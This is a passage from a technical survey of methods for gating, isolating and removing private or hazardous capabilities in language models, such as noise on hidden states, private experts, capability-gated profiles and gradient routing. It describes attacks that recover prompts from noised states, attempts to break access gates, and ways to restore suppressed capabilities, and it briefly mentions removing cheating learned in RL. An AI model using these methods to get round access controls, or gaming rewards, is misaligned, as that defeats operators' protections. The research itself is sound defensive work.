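The natural defence is to add random noise to the states before storing them. Noise also disturbs the model's predictions if the software uses the stored states again. For small noise with covariance Σ, the expected change in the next-token probabilities, measured by the sum Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) that also appears in distillation, is about

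½ tr(*F*Σ),

where tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix and *F*, the *Fisher information*, records how sensitive the predictions are to a nudge in each direction. The unit is the *nat*, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. A defender would like to put the noise where *F* is small, so that the attacker suffers and the model doesn't.

Bell added noise to Mistral-7B's hidden states and tested whether an attacker could still identify the passage behind them. The attacker picked, from 500 candidates, the passage whose clean hidden state was closest to the noisy one. With equal noise in every direction, the attacker was right 93–95% of the time. This fell to 7% when the noise was concentrated in 128 well-chosen directions, for the same loss in model performance.

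The success disappeared once the attacker took account of the noise. An adaptive attacker who knows Σ ranks each candidate state *h*_c by its *Mahalanobis distance* from the noisy state *h̃*,

(*h̃* − *h*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h̃* − *h*_c),

which gives little weight to the directions with a lot of noise. Suppose two prompts differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, and the noise has variance 100 in one and 0.01 in the other. An attacker who uses ordinary distance confuses the prompts about 46% of the time. One who uses Mahalanobis distance relies on the quiet coordinate and is wrong about three times in ten million. Against this attacker, the concentrated noise on Mistral-7B failed completely, with 100% of passages identified.

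Spreading the noise unevenly did protect the text. Bell's most robust recipe gives each coordinate noise in inverse proportion to the model's sensitivity to it. At a high setting, it cut exact reconstruction of the GPT-2 passages from 94% to zero, compared with 22.6% for equal noise in every direction. In searches over 50,000 candidates, it also held the best attacker to 0.1% or less at all 32 combinations of model and layer. But it ruined the model's predictions, shifting them by about 9 to 16 nats.

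In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell tested 1,536 combinations of noise type, noise level, model and layer. No combination let the model keep its original top prediction at least half the time while limiting the best attacker to success at most half the time. When the requirement for keeping the top prediction was lowered to 20% of the time, there were still none. At 10%, three combinations qualified, all in the earliest layers of GPT-2 Small.

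A theorem supports the same conclusion. If the noise in each direction is measured by how much it disturbs predictions, a total disturbance of *K* nats allows 2*K* of noise across all *d* dimensions, so at least one direction gets no more than 2*K*/*d*. With *K* = 1 and the 4,096 dimensions of Mistral-7B, that limit is about 0.0005, and two states that differ along that direction are easy to tell apart. The theorem doesn't show that real prompts differ along it, so it can't explain the 1,536 failures by itself. It also covers only Gaussian noise. Bell also tried compressing the states with a small trained network, and all 44 versions failed too.

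### A transformer with a separate memory

Noise works badly if the directions that distinguish prompts are also the ones the model needs for its predictions. Bell measures the overlap with a quantity called *G*_Mah, shortened here to *G*. If *S* is the covariance of the directions in which prompts differ, then

*G* = tr(*F*) tr(*S*) / [tr((*F*^½ *S* *F*^½)^½)]².

*G* is the factor by which the best-shaped noise should reduce the adaptive attacker's average signal, compared with equal noise in every direction that has the same predicted effect on the model's performance. When *F* and *S* are proportional, *G* is 1 and shaping the noise doesn't help. If there are only two directions, with 99% of the model's sensitivity in one and 99% of the differences between prompts in the other, *G* is about 25.

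Across five pretrained models, *G* ranged from 1.5 in GPT-2 Small to 9.3 in Qwen3-14B. Bell then built a *split-memory transformer* to raise it. Each hidden state has a narrow trunk *u* and a wide memory *v*. Leaving out the normalisation steps, each layer computes

*u*ₗ₊₁ = *u*ₗ + Block_u(*u*ₗ + γ*Av*ₗ)

*v*ₗ₊₁ = *v*ₗ + Block_v(*v*ₗ + *Bu*ₗ),

and the output depends directly only on the final trunk. The trunk feeds the memory freely, but the memory feeds the trunk only through the factor γ, which starts at 0.01. If γ were exactly zero, the network would have the form that the noninterference proof requires, with the memory as the private part. Noise in the memory would then cost nothing, although the memory would also contribute nothing to the answers.

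Bell trained a version with about 90 million parameters and a trunk of 64 numbers out of 768. At the three layers measured, *G* was between 20.7 and 32.7, compared with 1.1 to 1.3 for an ordinary transformer trained on the same text. The language-modelling loss rose from 4.23 to 6.08 nats, so the correct next token typically received about a sixth of the probability it had before. With a trunk of 128 numbers, the loss was 5.80 and *G* was between 7.3 and 11.7.

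The advantage in *G* held in models of up to a billion parameters, but the penalty grew as the models got larger. The values of *G* below are medians over the measured layers.

| Approximate size | *G*, split-memory | *G*, ordinary | Extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 9.77 | 1.60 | 1.18 |
| 90 million | 9.94 | 1.27 | 1.57 |
| 300 million | 28.79 | 1.19 | 2.00 |
| 1 billion | 23.43 | 1.28 | 2.15 |

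These numbers are rough. Repeating the 90-million-parameter run with different random starting values gave 9.94, 16.49 and 32.44, and Bell ran each of the other sizes only once. The ordinary models had the same width but more parameters (1.65 billion against 956 million at the largest size), which probably explains some of the penalty. All of the models in the table trained on only 164 million tokens, about a hundredth of what a billion-parameter model should get, so the penalty might shrink with more training data. One appendix gives the ordinary 90-million-parameter model a loss of about 5.6, which would make the penalty far smaller, but the main results and the scaling study both imply 4.23.

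A more serious problem is that a high *G* may not protect anyone. *G* predicts an average, and on the pretrained models it predicted the results of real attacks poorly. At a middle layer of Qwen3-14B, *G* was 8.3, yet the attacker identified every prompt, both with equal noise and with the noise that *G* assumes. Bell plots the split-memory model inside the region that the other models could not reach. An attack on that model's stored states would still be much better evidence than *G*, because the trunk has to reveal something about the text to predict the next word.

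Bell also tried to add the same structure to a trained model by fine-tuning GPT-2 Small with four penalties, but all four failed. Each penalty was supposed to rearrange the differences between prompts while keeping the outputs the same. The models could satisfy it by rescaling their hidden states and undoing the change later, much as a network can undo a rotation. In one case the distances between prompts shrank by 17%, but their proportions hardly changed, so an attacker could scale them back up. Another penalty made prompts almost three times as far apart.

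These failures are weak evidence that retrofitting is impossible. At least one penalty was too small to have much effect, and even the run with no penalty ended with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of about 1,330, which suggests the fine-tuning itself went badly. The comparison still favours building the split in from the start, because the trained architecture raised *G* at every size and the retrofits never produced the intended structure.

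### Features in reserved dimensions

In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) had more success with an already trained model, though their goal was simpler. They reserved 16 of the 3,072 numbers in the residual stream of Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) as flags for five subjects: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. They then fine-tuned all the parameters on about 100 million tokens of synthetic text, labelled by which subjects the answer required. A question about the world's most popular pet was labelled "dogs" even if the word never appeared.

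At first, they wrote the correct flags into every layer themselves, so that the model could learn to use them. They then stopped and trained the model to produce the flags, by minimising

*L* = *L*_LM + λ*L*_flag,

where *L*_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss, *L*_flag is the squared error of the flags, and λ rises during training. Nothing in the second term rewards the model for using the flags. The other 3,056 numbers were unrestricted, so the model could have written correct flags and gone on relying on its old representations.

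The model came to depend on the flags. When asked for a funny story with the flags for animals and dogs forced on, it wrote about a dog. With animals on and dogs off, it wrote about owls and squirrels. With animals, dogs and programming all forced on, it wrote about a dog that learns to code.

Ye and Cui then trained linear probes to detect each subject at layer 10, using all the numbers in the original model but only the unreserved ones in the fine-tuned model.

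| Subject | Original model | Fine-tuned, without the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Finance (no flag) | 87.0% | 85.4% |

Accuracy fell by about 10 points on average on the five subjects, but by only 1.6 points on finance, which had no flag. They conclude that the model had begun to drop its duplicate copies because the space was useful for other things. The finance result makes this plausible, but only part of the information moved. A probe could still detect programming 93% of the time without the flags, and a nonlinear probe might find more.

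The information that moved into the sixteen activations also identifies only which subject a text needs. Sixteen activations can't contain Phi-3-Mini's knowledge of dogs. That knowledge is in the weights, and the flag controls whether later layers use it. The flag is best described as a new control signal that partly replaced the model's own. It resembles the topic detector that can make an unlearned model seem to have forgotten a topic, except that the developers know where this one is.

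An operator could use such a flag as a gate in a hosted model, though not in one that people can download. The flag did little harm to the model's text prediction. Perplexity on a standard test rose from 11.04 to 11.16 with 16 reserved numbers, and to 12.22 with 128. But steering a story away from dogs doesn't show that the model can't answer questions about them.

### From hidden states to weights

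A probe may detect information in a model's hidden states that the model doesn't use. In BERT, probes detect parts of speech best in the earlier layers, but Belrose and colleagues found that erasing this information did the most damage at layer 11, near the end. A developer therefore can't use a probe result to identify which weights to remove.

The absence of information can mislead in the same way. If an eraser worked perfectly at one layer, nothing could recover the concept from any token's hidden state there, including the later layers, which have nothing else to work from. A fact about the input, such as the gender of the person in a biography, would then be completely protected from that layer onwards.

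However, much of what developers want to keep private is in the model's weights rather than the input. If a model has memorized a whistleblower's name, for example, an MLP adds the name to the residual stream partway through the network. An eraser placed before that MLP acts too early to remove the name. One placed afterwards can stop the name from reaching the answer, but the MLP still stores it, and anyone who has the weights can run the network without the eraser.

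## Can a gate be fitted to a model that is already trained?

A developer can fit a reliable gate to a trained model if the private capability is new and has parameters of its own. Gating an ability the model already has is much harder. In the most careful attempt so far, the gates lowered accuracy on held-out hazardous questions by about 4 points in biology and 5 in chemistry, and not at all in cybersecurity.

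### Adding private experts to a frozen model

Huang and Singh add 16 private experts at each of two late layers of a frozen mixture-of-experts model. The new experts have the same architecture as the original ones. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they have 151 million parameters in total, about half a percent of the model.

A router normally gives each expert a score and runs the ones with the highest scores. Huang and Singh change the scores before the router chooses:

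adjusted score of expert *e* = *z*ₑ + *m*ₑ,

where *z*ₑ is the router's own score, and *m*ₑ is 0 if the request may use the expert and −∞ if it may not. Suppose the router picks two experts from four, and scores the public ones 2 and 1 and the private ones 5 and 4. Without the mask, both private experts run. With it, an unauthorised request leaves scores of 2, 1, −∞ and −∞, so both public experts run. A finite penalty would be unsafe, because a prompt that raised the private scores far enough could overcome it.

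A missing or malformed permission counts as a denial. For an authorised request, the model uses only private experts at those two layers and the original network everywhere else.

Huang and Singh switched on the private experts and trained them on 16 million tokens of examples in which a model calls software tools. They then tried to break the gate with 64 scenarios, including prompts that claimed special authority, batches that mixed authorised and unauthorised requests, and caches left over from authorised requests. No private expert ran in any of the 96 cases where the gate should have denied access. Because the routing log could be wrong, they also attached counters directly to the private experts. The counters and the log both recorded 11,616 rows of input.

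For comparison, they put a LoRA adapter of almost the same size behind a request gate. Parts of the adapter ran 2,887,794 times when the gate allowed access and 1,225 times when it denied access. The gate therefore didn't fully exclude the adapter, although the second count is only 0.04% of the first. This result doesn't rule out adapters, because the comparison tested only one implementation, with a gate added after the main experiment. An operator who never loads the adapter for unauthorised requests would exclude it completely. But a developer should still count how often parts of the adapter run when access is denied.

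*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) leaves more of the decision to the network. The system represents the user's access key as a special token, and a small trained gate reads the hidden state at that token and selects an adapter. Such a gate may be very accurate, but its accuracy has to be measured, whereas a mask set outside the network needs no training to recognise an authorised user.

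The private experts helped on some tests and not on others:

| Model and test | Tasks | Public model | Private experts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, tasks similar to the training data | 100 | 56.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen, external tool-use test | 75 | 50.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen, sealed test with complex constraints | 160 | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, tasks similar to the training data | 100 | 9.0% | 36.0% |

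The gain of 5.0 points is weak evidence because it comes from five tasks that only the private version solved. If the two versions were equally good, all five differences would favour the same version about 6% of the time. The gain of 21.3 points is much more convincing because the private version solved 16 extra tasks and lost none. On the sealed test, which Huang and Singh opened only once after finalizing their methods, the private version solved 23 tasks, one fewer than the public model. The LoRA adapter reached 70.7% on the external test, so the main advantage of private experts there was that excluding them was easier to enforce and check.

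Closing the gate does not remove capabilities the public model already had, so Huang and Singh warn operators never to present a denied request as proof that the user cannot elicit a capability.

The method suits information that the public model never saw, such as a company's internal project names. The public weights are frozen during the private training, so they cannot learn the names from it, and nobody can extract the names from the public model unless they can guess them. For a subject that ordinary pretraining teaches, the developer would need a base model trained on filtered data, and could then add a private module such as a LoRA adapter.

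### Private experts from several owners

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, had already used a frozen public model in this way on a larger scale, so that organisations could contribute to one model without sharing their data. Each organisation copies the public model's MLPs to make a new expert and trains that expert on its own data. The public expert and the attention layers stay frozen, so every new expert learns to work with the same public model.

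The router can also be split into separate parts, one for each expert. It scores each expert by taking the dot product *r*ᵢ · *x*, where *x* is the current activations and *r*ᵢ is a list of numbers for that expert. Each owner trains only its own *r*ᵢ, starting from an average numerical representation of its documents. The developer stacks these lists into one table to assemble the full model, and can remove an owner's contribution by deleting its expert and its row of the table.

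The largest version had 37 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues trained experts on seven datasets that stood in for closed data, including news, code and academic papers. Across 31 tasks, the combined model improved on the public model by an average of 41% in relative terms. It also beat earlier methods of merging separately trained models by about 10%.

Deleting an expert removes all of its data's influence because no other part of the model trained on that data. An optional step would weaken this guarantee. In that step, owners pick public documents that resemble their private ones, and the developer tunes the whole router on everyone's picks. If one owner withdrew, the other rows of the router would still reflect that owner's picks. For a strict guarantee, the developer would have to skip this step or repeat it without the departing owner.

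When an owner withdraws their expert, the remaining experts may still supply much of the ability it provided, as with the security domains of Tiwari and colleagues.

### When other training has followed the private update

Developers often fine-tune a model's own weights on private data instead of adding a separate module. If they save the weights before and after, they can subtract the difference and recover the original model exactly. This is a simple use of *task arithmetic*, which edits models by adding and subtracting differences between sets of weights. The subtraction is no longer exact once the model is trained further.

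*Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (Sweeney, 2026) studies a model that first learns private facts and then goes through safety training, which teaches it to refuse questions about them. Let θ be the original weights, Δ the change from the private training, and *T* the safety training as a function from starting weights to final weights. The developer has *T*(θ + Δ) and wants *T*(θ), the model that the same safety training would have produced if the private facts had never been learned.

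A model with two weights, *x* and *y*, shows the difficulty. Let the original weights be (0, 0) and the private update (1, 0). The later training takes one gradient step of size 1 on the loss

0.05(*x* − 4*y*)².

At (1, 0) the gradient is (0.1, −0.4), so the step moves the weights to (0.9, 0.4). Without the private update, the model would have started at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero, and stayed there. The private update's effect on the weights has therefore changed from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.4).

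Subtracting λ times the saved update (1, 0) leaves (0.9 − λ, 0.4). The best choice is λ = 0.9, which leaves an error of 0.4 because no multiple of the update can change the second weight.

For a real network, Sweeney uses the approximation

*T*(θ + Δ) ≈ *T*(θ) + *J*Δ,

where the matrix *J* records how much each final weight would change if each starting weight changed slightly. In the example, *J*Δ is (0.9, 0.4). Let *e* be the part of *J*Δ at right angles to Δ, which here has length 0.4. Sweeney proves that subtracting any multiple of Δ leaves an error of at least

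‖*e*‖ − ½*L*‖Δ‖²,

while subtracting *J*Δ leaves an error of at most ½*L*‖Δ‖². The constant *L* limits how much the effect of a change in the starting weights can itself vary. If Δ became ten times smaller, ‖*e*‖ would also become ten times smaller, but the other term would become a hundred times smaller. For small updates, subtracting *J*Δ is therefore far more accurate whenever later training has turned the update in a new direction.

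Computing *J* directly would be impractical, so Sweeney estimates *J*Δ from two complete runs:

½[*T*(θ + Δ) − *T*(θ − Δ)].

The developer already has the first model, but getting the second requires repeating the safety training from θ − Δ. In the two-weight example, this run starts at (−1, 0) and ends at (−0.9, −0.4), so the formula gives exactly (0.9, 0.4). Sweeney calls the difference between the estimate and the original update, here (−0.1, 0.4), a *process sidecar*. The edit subtracts λ times the private update and γ times the sidecar. According to the theory, both λ and γ should be set to 1.

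Sweeney tested the method on three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, running 20 trials on each. The models learned 64 random codes through LoRA fine-tuning and then went through safety training. In each trial, a fixed rule chose λ and γ from 24 combinations using validation data.

The sidecar edit restored the model's tendency to refuse better than ordinary subtraction did in all 60 trials. On a scale where 0 is the unedited model and 1 is the model that never learned the codes, its average advantage was 0.33 to 0.44, depending on the model. The edit did not beat subtraction at forgetting, since both methods made the true code almost impossible to pick out from 31 decoys. Sweeney then repeated the comparison on new data, adding an 8-billion-parameter model, and the sidecar did better in all 70 trials.

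It is less clear that the theorem explains the advantage. In the new trials on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the rule chose γ = −0.5 in 13 of 20 cases and γ = 2 in the other 7. A negative γ moves the weights opposite to the theorem's correction, which Sweeney attributes to effects that the first-order theory leaves out. The extra coefficient still helped when compared with a search over equally many candidates with λ = γ, but this comparison did not test whether another extra direction would have helped as much.

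The method also requires the weights from before and after the private training, as well as the safety data, its order and the random seed. A developer with all of this could rerun the safety training from θ and get the desired model directly, for about the same compute. Sweeney's reason to edit instead is that this preserves features of the released model that come from its particular training run. That advantage is fairly small in most cases, so the theorem seems more useful as a warning about ordinary subtraction than as the basis for a removal service.

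### Why the order of training matters

Unlearning from the final weights runs into a related problem if the developer has lost the training history. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether *local* unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set, can make a model match one retrained without that data.

In linear regression, two models that learned the same datasets in different orders usually end with slightly different weights, and gradient ascent provably magnifies the difference. For example, if a model has one weight *w* and its loss on a forget example with input 1 and target *y* is (*w* − *y*)², each ascent step of size 0.05 multiplies the distance between *w* and *y* by 1.1. The distance between any two such models grows by the same factor, so two that begin 0.01 apart are about 1.2 apart after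 50 steps and cannot both be close to the same retrained model.

Yu and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets, including a safety dataset, in four different orders. They then tried to unlearn the safety dataset with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO. The effect of unlearning on accuracy in grade-school mathematics varied by more than 20% between orders. The models also tended to unlearn the safety dataset most slowly when they had been trained on it last.

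The theorem assumes one retrained target for both models. A developer could instead give each model its own target, trained in the same order but without the forgotten data, as Sweeney does. A method that uses only the final weights and the forget set still can't directly determine which target applies. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use a retain set or prepare for removal during training.

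A separate private module avoids both problems if the developer leaves it out of all later training. The public weights then never absorb the private update, so nobody has to calculate how later training changed that update.

### Gating what the model already knows

Some methods gate an existing ability by training the model to refuse. In *Locket*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) designed one for chatbot companies that want to charge separately for features such as mathematics or coding. They train adapters that make the model refuse requests for a locked feature. In their tests, the model refused every locked request and lost less than 7% of its performance on other features, and fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded. Because the ability stays in the base model, anyone with the weights could leave out the adapter and use the feature.

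Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, try to limit the computation itself. Their *nested least-privilege networks* replace a weight matrix *W* with a product of two matrices, *W* ≈ *BA*. This product is a sum of simple pieces, each made from one column of *B* and one row of *A*. The operator keeps only the first *g* pieces:

*W*(*g*) = *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂ + … + *B*_g*A*_g.

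Suppose *W* turns the input (*x*, *y*) into (3*x*, *y*). The first piece produces (3*x*, 0) and the second produces (0, *y*). The layer outputs (3*x*, *y*) as before when *g* = 2, (3*x*, 0) when *g* = 1, and (0, 0) when *g* = 0. Lowering *g* restricts the layer's output to fewer directions, and raising it back to 2 restores the original computation.

Rauba and colleagues got the starting pieces from *singular value decomposition*, a standard method that orders them from the largest effect to the smallest. Dropping the later pieces ruined the models' ability to predict text, so the researchers fine-tuned the pieces on about a billion tokens of general text. Each training step ran the model twice, once with every piece and once with a randomly chosen *g*, and reduced both errors. After fine-tuning, performance fell gradually as *g* fell.

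This training gives the operator a smooth control, but it does not separate private knowledge from general knowledge. When *g* is low, it trains the remaining pieces to do as well as they can on all kinds of text, so if that text includes biology, the pieces that always stay on learn biology too. Rauba and colleagues say that a given *g* need not correspond to any particular capability.

Their tests on simple puzzles show that a model can keep much of a capability after its rank (the number of pieces) is reduced. At a sixteenth of the maximum rank, Pythia-1B's accuracy at finding one string inside another fell from almost 100% to about 76%, while Llama-3.2-1B still scored about 97%. In some tests, the software raised *g* whenever the model was uncertain. That may be a good way to save computation, but it would be a poor security rule because a user could gain access by writing a confusing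 prompt.

They also tested whether a low *g* removes information or only hides it. They told Pythia-1B to ignore a question about balanced brackets and write a poem about the moon. With *g* at 512 or more, a linear probe could still read the correct answer from the last layer. With *g* at 64 or less, the probe fell to near chance, but so did the model's accuracy at answering such questions. The low setting probably removed this computation, at least in a form that a linear probe could read. But it cut back the whole network, so it wouldn't help an operator who wants to remove one subject and keep the rest.

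Rauba and colleagues gave different layers different settings and searched for combinations that would suppress particular subjects. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they found some that lowered scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, with little damage to the other subjects they tested.

### Different settings for different users

Vanagas and colleagues turn this into a system they call *capability-gated deployment*, which serves many users from one set of weights. In Qwen3-1.7B, they put a separate dial on each of the three weight matrices in each of the 28 MLPs. Ten settings on each of the 84 dials give 10⁸⁴ combinations. The operator searches for a combination, or *profile*, that suits each user, and software outside the prompt applies it.

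A profile should achieve behavioural separation (the model's answers have near-chance accuracy), representational separation (probes have near-chance accuracy) and *retention* (accuracy on permitted subjects falls by no more than a set amount).

The difference between the two kinds of separation gives a measure of hiding. Let ε be the smallest margin above chance that covers the model's accuracy, and δ the smallest margin that covers the best probe. The *masking gap* is

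μ = δ − ε.

Suppose chance is 25%, the model answers 27% of questions correctly, and the best probe recovers the right answer 60% of the time. Then ε is 2 points, δ is 35 points and the gap is 33 points, so most of the knowledge is still in the model. Vanagas and colleagues call such a control a *filter*. If the best probe recovered the right answer only 28% of the time, the gap would be 1 point, and they would call the control a *gate*.

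A small gap is useful evidence only when the model's accuracy has fallen a lot. A control that did nothing could also have a gap of zero, because the model and the probe would both keep their original accuracy.

To test the profiles fairly, Vanagas and colleagues split every set of questions in half before measuring anything, searched for profiles on one half, and used the other half for a single final test. The search rewarded lower accuracy only down to chance, because a model that scores below chance must still be identifying the right answers to avoid them. It also limited the increase in perplexity to 10%. The table shows the profiles they chose for the three subjects in WMDP, where chance is 25%.

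| Subject | Drop on the search half (points) | Drop on the held-out half (points) | Held-out accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 | 3.8 | 65.1% → 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 16.0 | 5.3 | 47.8% → 42.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 | −1.0 | 41.6% → 42.6% |

The effect shrank because the search tried many profiles and partly selected ones that did well on its own questions by chance. Chemistry had only about 200 questions in each half, so chance alone could easily move an accuracy by 3 or 4 points. The search results also understated the side effects. Scores in related permitted subjects appeared to rise by 2 or 3 points on the search half but fell by 0.6 to 2.3 points on the held-out half.

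None of these profiles came close to separating a capability from the model. The biology profile removed less than a tenth of the model's advantage over chance, and the cybersecurity profile removed none of it and also exceeded the perplexity limit. When Vanagas and colleagues repeated the work on SmolLM2-1.7B, held-out accuracy fell by 6.1 points in biology and 2.5 in cybersecurity, and rose by 4.1 in chemistry.

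Cybersecurity was harder to suppress partly because the model knew less of it to begin with. On questions that the full model answered correctly, single dials affected cybersecurity about as much as biology, and chemistry was unusually easy to disturb. Turning down a dial usually weakened hazardous and ordinary subjects together, as we would expect if they were entangled.

### Did the dials remove anything?

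Vanagas and colleagues conclude that their profiles removed knowledge instead of masking it. They tested this by comparing the drop in the model's accuracy with the drop in a linear probe's accuracy. For reference, they also built a pure filter, which left the full model unchanged and scrambled its four answer letters at the end. On the held-out half, the masking in their profiles was 13% of the pure filter's in biology, 7% in chemistry and −5% in cybersecurity.

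These percentages are small, but so were the changes in accuracy. In biology, the full model scores 40 points above chance, so the pure filter has at least 40 points of knowledge to hide. Thirteen percent of that is over 5 points, more than the 3.8-point drop in accuracy. By this arithmetic, the probe lost nothing, and the profile may have masked everything it suppressed. Differences of a point or two could easily be noise, but the biology result is little evidence of removal.

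Chemistry fits the conclusion somewhat better, because 7% of the filter's effect is less than half of the 5.3-point drop. But the chemistry probe was weak. Even with full access, it recovered the right answer only 34% of the time, while the model was right 48% of the time. A probe that misses so much knowledge at the start can't show convincingly that the knowledge has gone. Vanagas and colleagues also trained probes on every layer and found that knowledge of the restricted subjects passed through all the gated layers and was still readable at the end.

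### Combining restrictions

An operator may need to apply several restrictions to one user. If one profile restricts biology and another restricts chemistry, the combined profile uses the lower of the two settings on every dial. Vanagas and colleagues summarise the result as "security composes, utility does not".

The part about security assumes that turning down a dial never raises accuracy on a restricted subject, which would make a combined profile at least as restrictive as either profile alone. This is not strictly true, since accuracy rose in 383 of 2,016 measurements of single dials, by up to 4.3 points. But on held-out questions, no combined profile restored more than 2.4 points of the accuracy that its component profiles had suppressed, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

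Two profiles together can make a model useless even when neither reduces its measured accuracy alone. Suppose that on every permitted question the right answer scores 1 point higher than the next best, and each profile reduces this lead by 0.6. With either profile alone the lead is 0.4, so the model answers every question correctly. With both it is −0.2, so the model answers every question wrongly. Vanagas and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that no formula based on the damage each profile does alone can give a useful limit on their combined damage.

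Similarly, in SmolLM2, no single profile changed accuracy on a group of unrelated subjects, including philosophy and history, by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points on the held-out half. In Qwen3-1.7B, every combination of profiles exceeded the 10% limit on perplexity, by as much as 27 percentage points. An operator would have to test each combination that users might receive, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each new restriction.

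Users can also combine their access. Two people who are both barred from a subject may have different profiles, so each may get answers that the other can't, and by sharing them they can do at least as well as the better of the two. Vanagas and colleagues therefore also require separation under a combined profile that takes the higher of the two users' settings at every dial. Three of their four combined profiles were the full model, because the original profiles had turned down entirely different dials.

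All of these results assume that users see only the model's answers and can't change its weights. Someone with the files could reset every dial to its highest setting. A developer could delete the unused pieces before releasing the model, but Rauba and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may restore a suppressed capability, and the remaining pieces have already been trained on a billion tokens to work without the others.

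## How does training confine a capability to a removable module?

Training can confine a capability to a module if the developer labels the private data in advance and lets that data update the module more than the rest of the network. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting such modules left a network that predicted private text about as poorly as one never trained on it. Adding small adapters to a model trained without the private data worked about as well, so keeping private data away from the shared weights may matter more than the design of the module.

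### One expert for each kind of text

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced the learned router of a mixture-of-experts model with labels for the kind of text. They trained on eight kinds, including court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments, and gave every layer one MLP expert for each. Only the medical experts processed and learned from medical papers, for example, but the attention layers learned from all eight kinds of text.

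To test removal, Gururangan and colleagues deleted one expert from every layer of a small model and measured the model's perplexity on the kind of text that expert was trained on. On average, perplexity rose from 18.2 to 28.5. Models retrained without that text reached 30.6, so deletion removed about five-sixths of the benefit of training on it. They warn that deletion doesn't guarantee forgetting, because the shared layers have also learned from the deleted expert's text.

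The design suits large bodies of text better than small private subjects, because each expert has to learn basic grammar from its own data. When Roland and colleagues later tried it with four small subjects, the model did badly even on general text.

### Masking what the network learns

A training step has two passes. The forward pass computes a prediction, and the backward pass works back from the error to find the gradient for each weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, changed only the backward pass. For each piece of training text, the developer chooses a mask *m* for certain activations, and training uses

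gradient passed back = *m* × ordinary gradient.

The gradient passes as usual when the mask *m* is 1 and stops when *m* is 0. A general neuron can therefore help predict a sentence about viruses while the mask limits what the neuron's weights learn from that sentence.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", and routed their gradients to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary text, so deletion alone did not affect virology specifically. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text and retrained it briefly on two virology examples. After this, the loss was still 0.18 nats above its original value on virology text and 0.03 nats above it on ordinary text. The separation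 is real but modest, since an extra 0.18 nats means the correct token typically gets about 17% less probability.

Masking a neuron's activation stops its incoming weights from learning from private text, but not its outgoing weights. Suppose an MLP computes *y* = *W*₂*h*, where *h* = σ(*W*₁*x*) holds the neurons' activations. The gradient for *W*₁ passes through *h*, where the mask blocks it. The gradient for *W*₂ is the gradient at *y* multiplied by *h*, so it never passes through the mask. The mask also blocks part of the gradient to earlier layers, which disrupts their training.

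*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with *selective gradient masking*. The method computes every gradient normally, then sets the gradients for the general weights to zero. On clearly general text, it also switches off the private weights in the forward pass, so that the general part learns to work without them.

Researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer for biology. After deleting the reserved part, they fine-tuned the model until it predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model did. Relearning took 350 steps, compared with 50 for a model that had unlearned biology through RMU. Models trained without biology articles took 325 steps, or 350 if the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method's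 main drawback was weaker general performance, equivalent to training with about 5% less compute.

Extraction also requires the private part to contain the capability, and the strict version of the method did poorly at this. Before deletion, the complete model predicted biology text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. The developer could remove biology from the network but would have no good biology model to offer authorised users. With looser masks and 256 reserved neurons per layer, the figure rose to 70%. However, the looser version left more biology capability after deletion, equivalent to about 12% of the compute, against 5% for filtering.

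In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) route gradients into adapters on a pretrained model, aiming to remove cheating that the model learns in later training.

### How GRAM works

*Gradient-routed auxiliary modules*, or GRAM, is the method of modular pretraining that Roland and colleagues published in July 2026. It keeps separate modules for private subjects, as DEMix does, but adds a large shared MLP so that the modules don't have to learn grammar for themselves. Each layer computes

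*h*_out = *E*₁(*h*_in) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*_in) + … + *m*_N*E*_N(*h*_in).

Here *E*₁ is the *core MLP*, which always runs. The others are small *auxiliary modules*, one for each private subject, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off. During training, the data's label determines these values, so the network has no learned router that a prompt could influence.

On a batch of virology text, the virology module runs along with the core, which here includes the attention layers and everything else the subjects share. The other modules neither run nor learn. The batch always updates the virology module, but it updates the core only with probability *p*_as, called *auxiliary spread*. If *p*_as is 0.5, out of 100 virology batches, all 100 update the virology module and about 50 also update the core.

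Training on a batch of general text always runs and updates the core. With probability *p*_cr, called *core robustness*, it also runs and updates one randomly chosen auxiliary module. Without this step, the core would never be trained on general text with a module attached, so switching one on for an authorised user could disturb the model's ordinary answers.

After training, the operator sets *m*ᵢ to 0 for each subject a user may not access. A developer who wants to publish the weights can delete those subjects' modules from the files, which removes their terms from the sum entirely.

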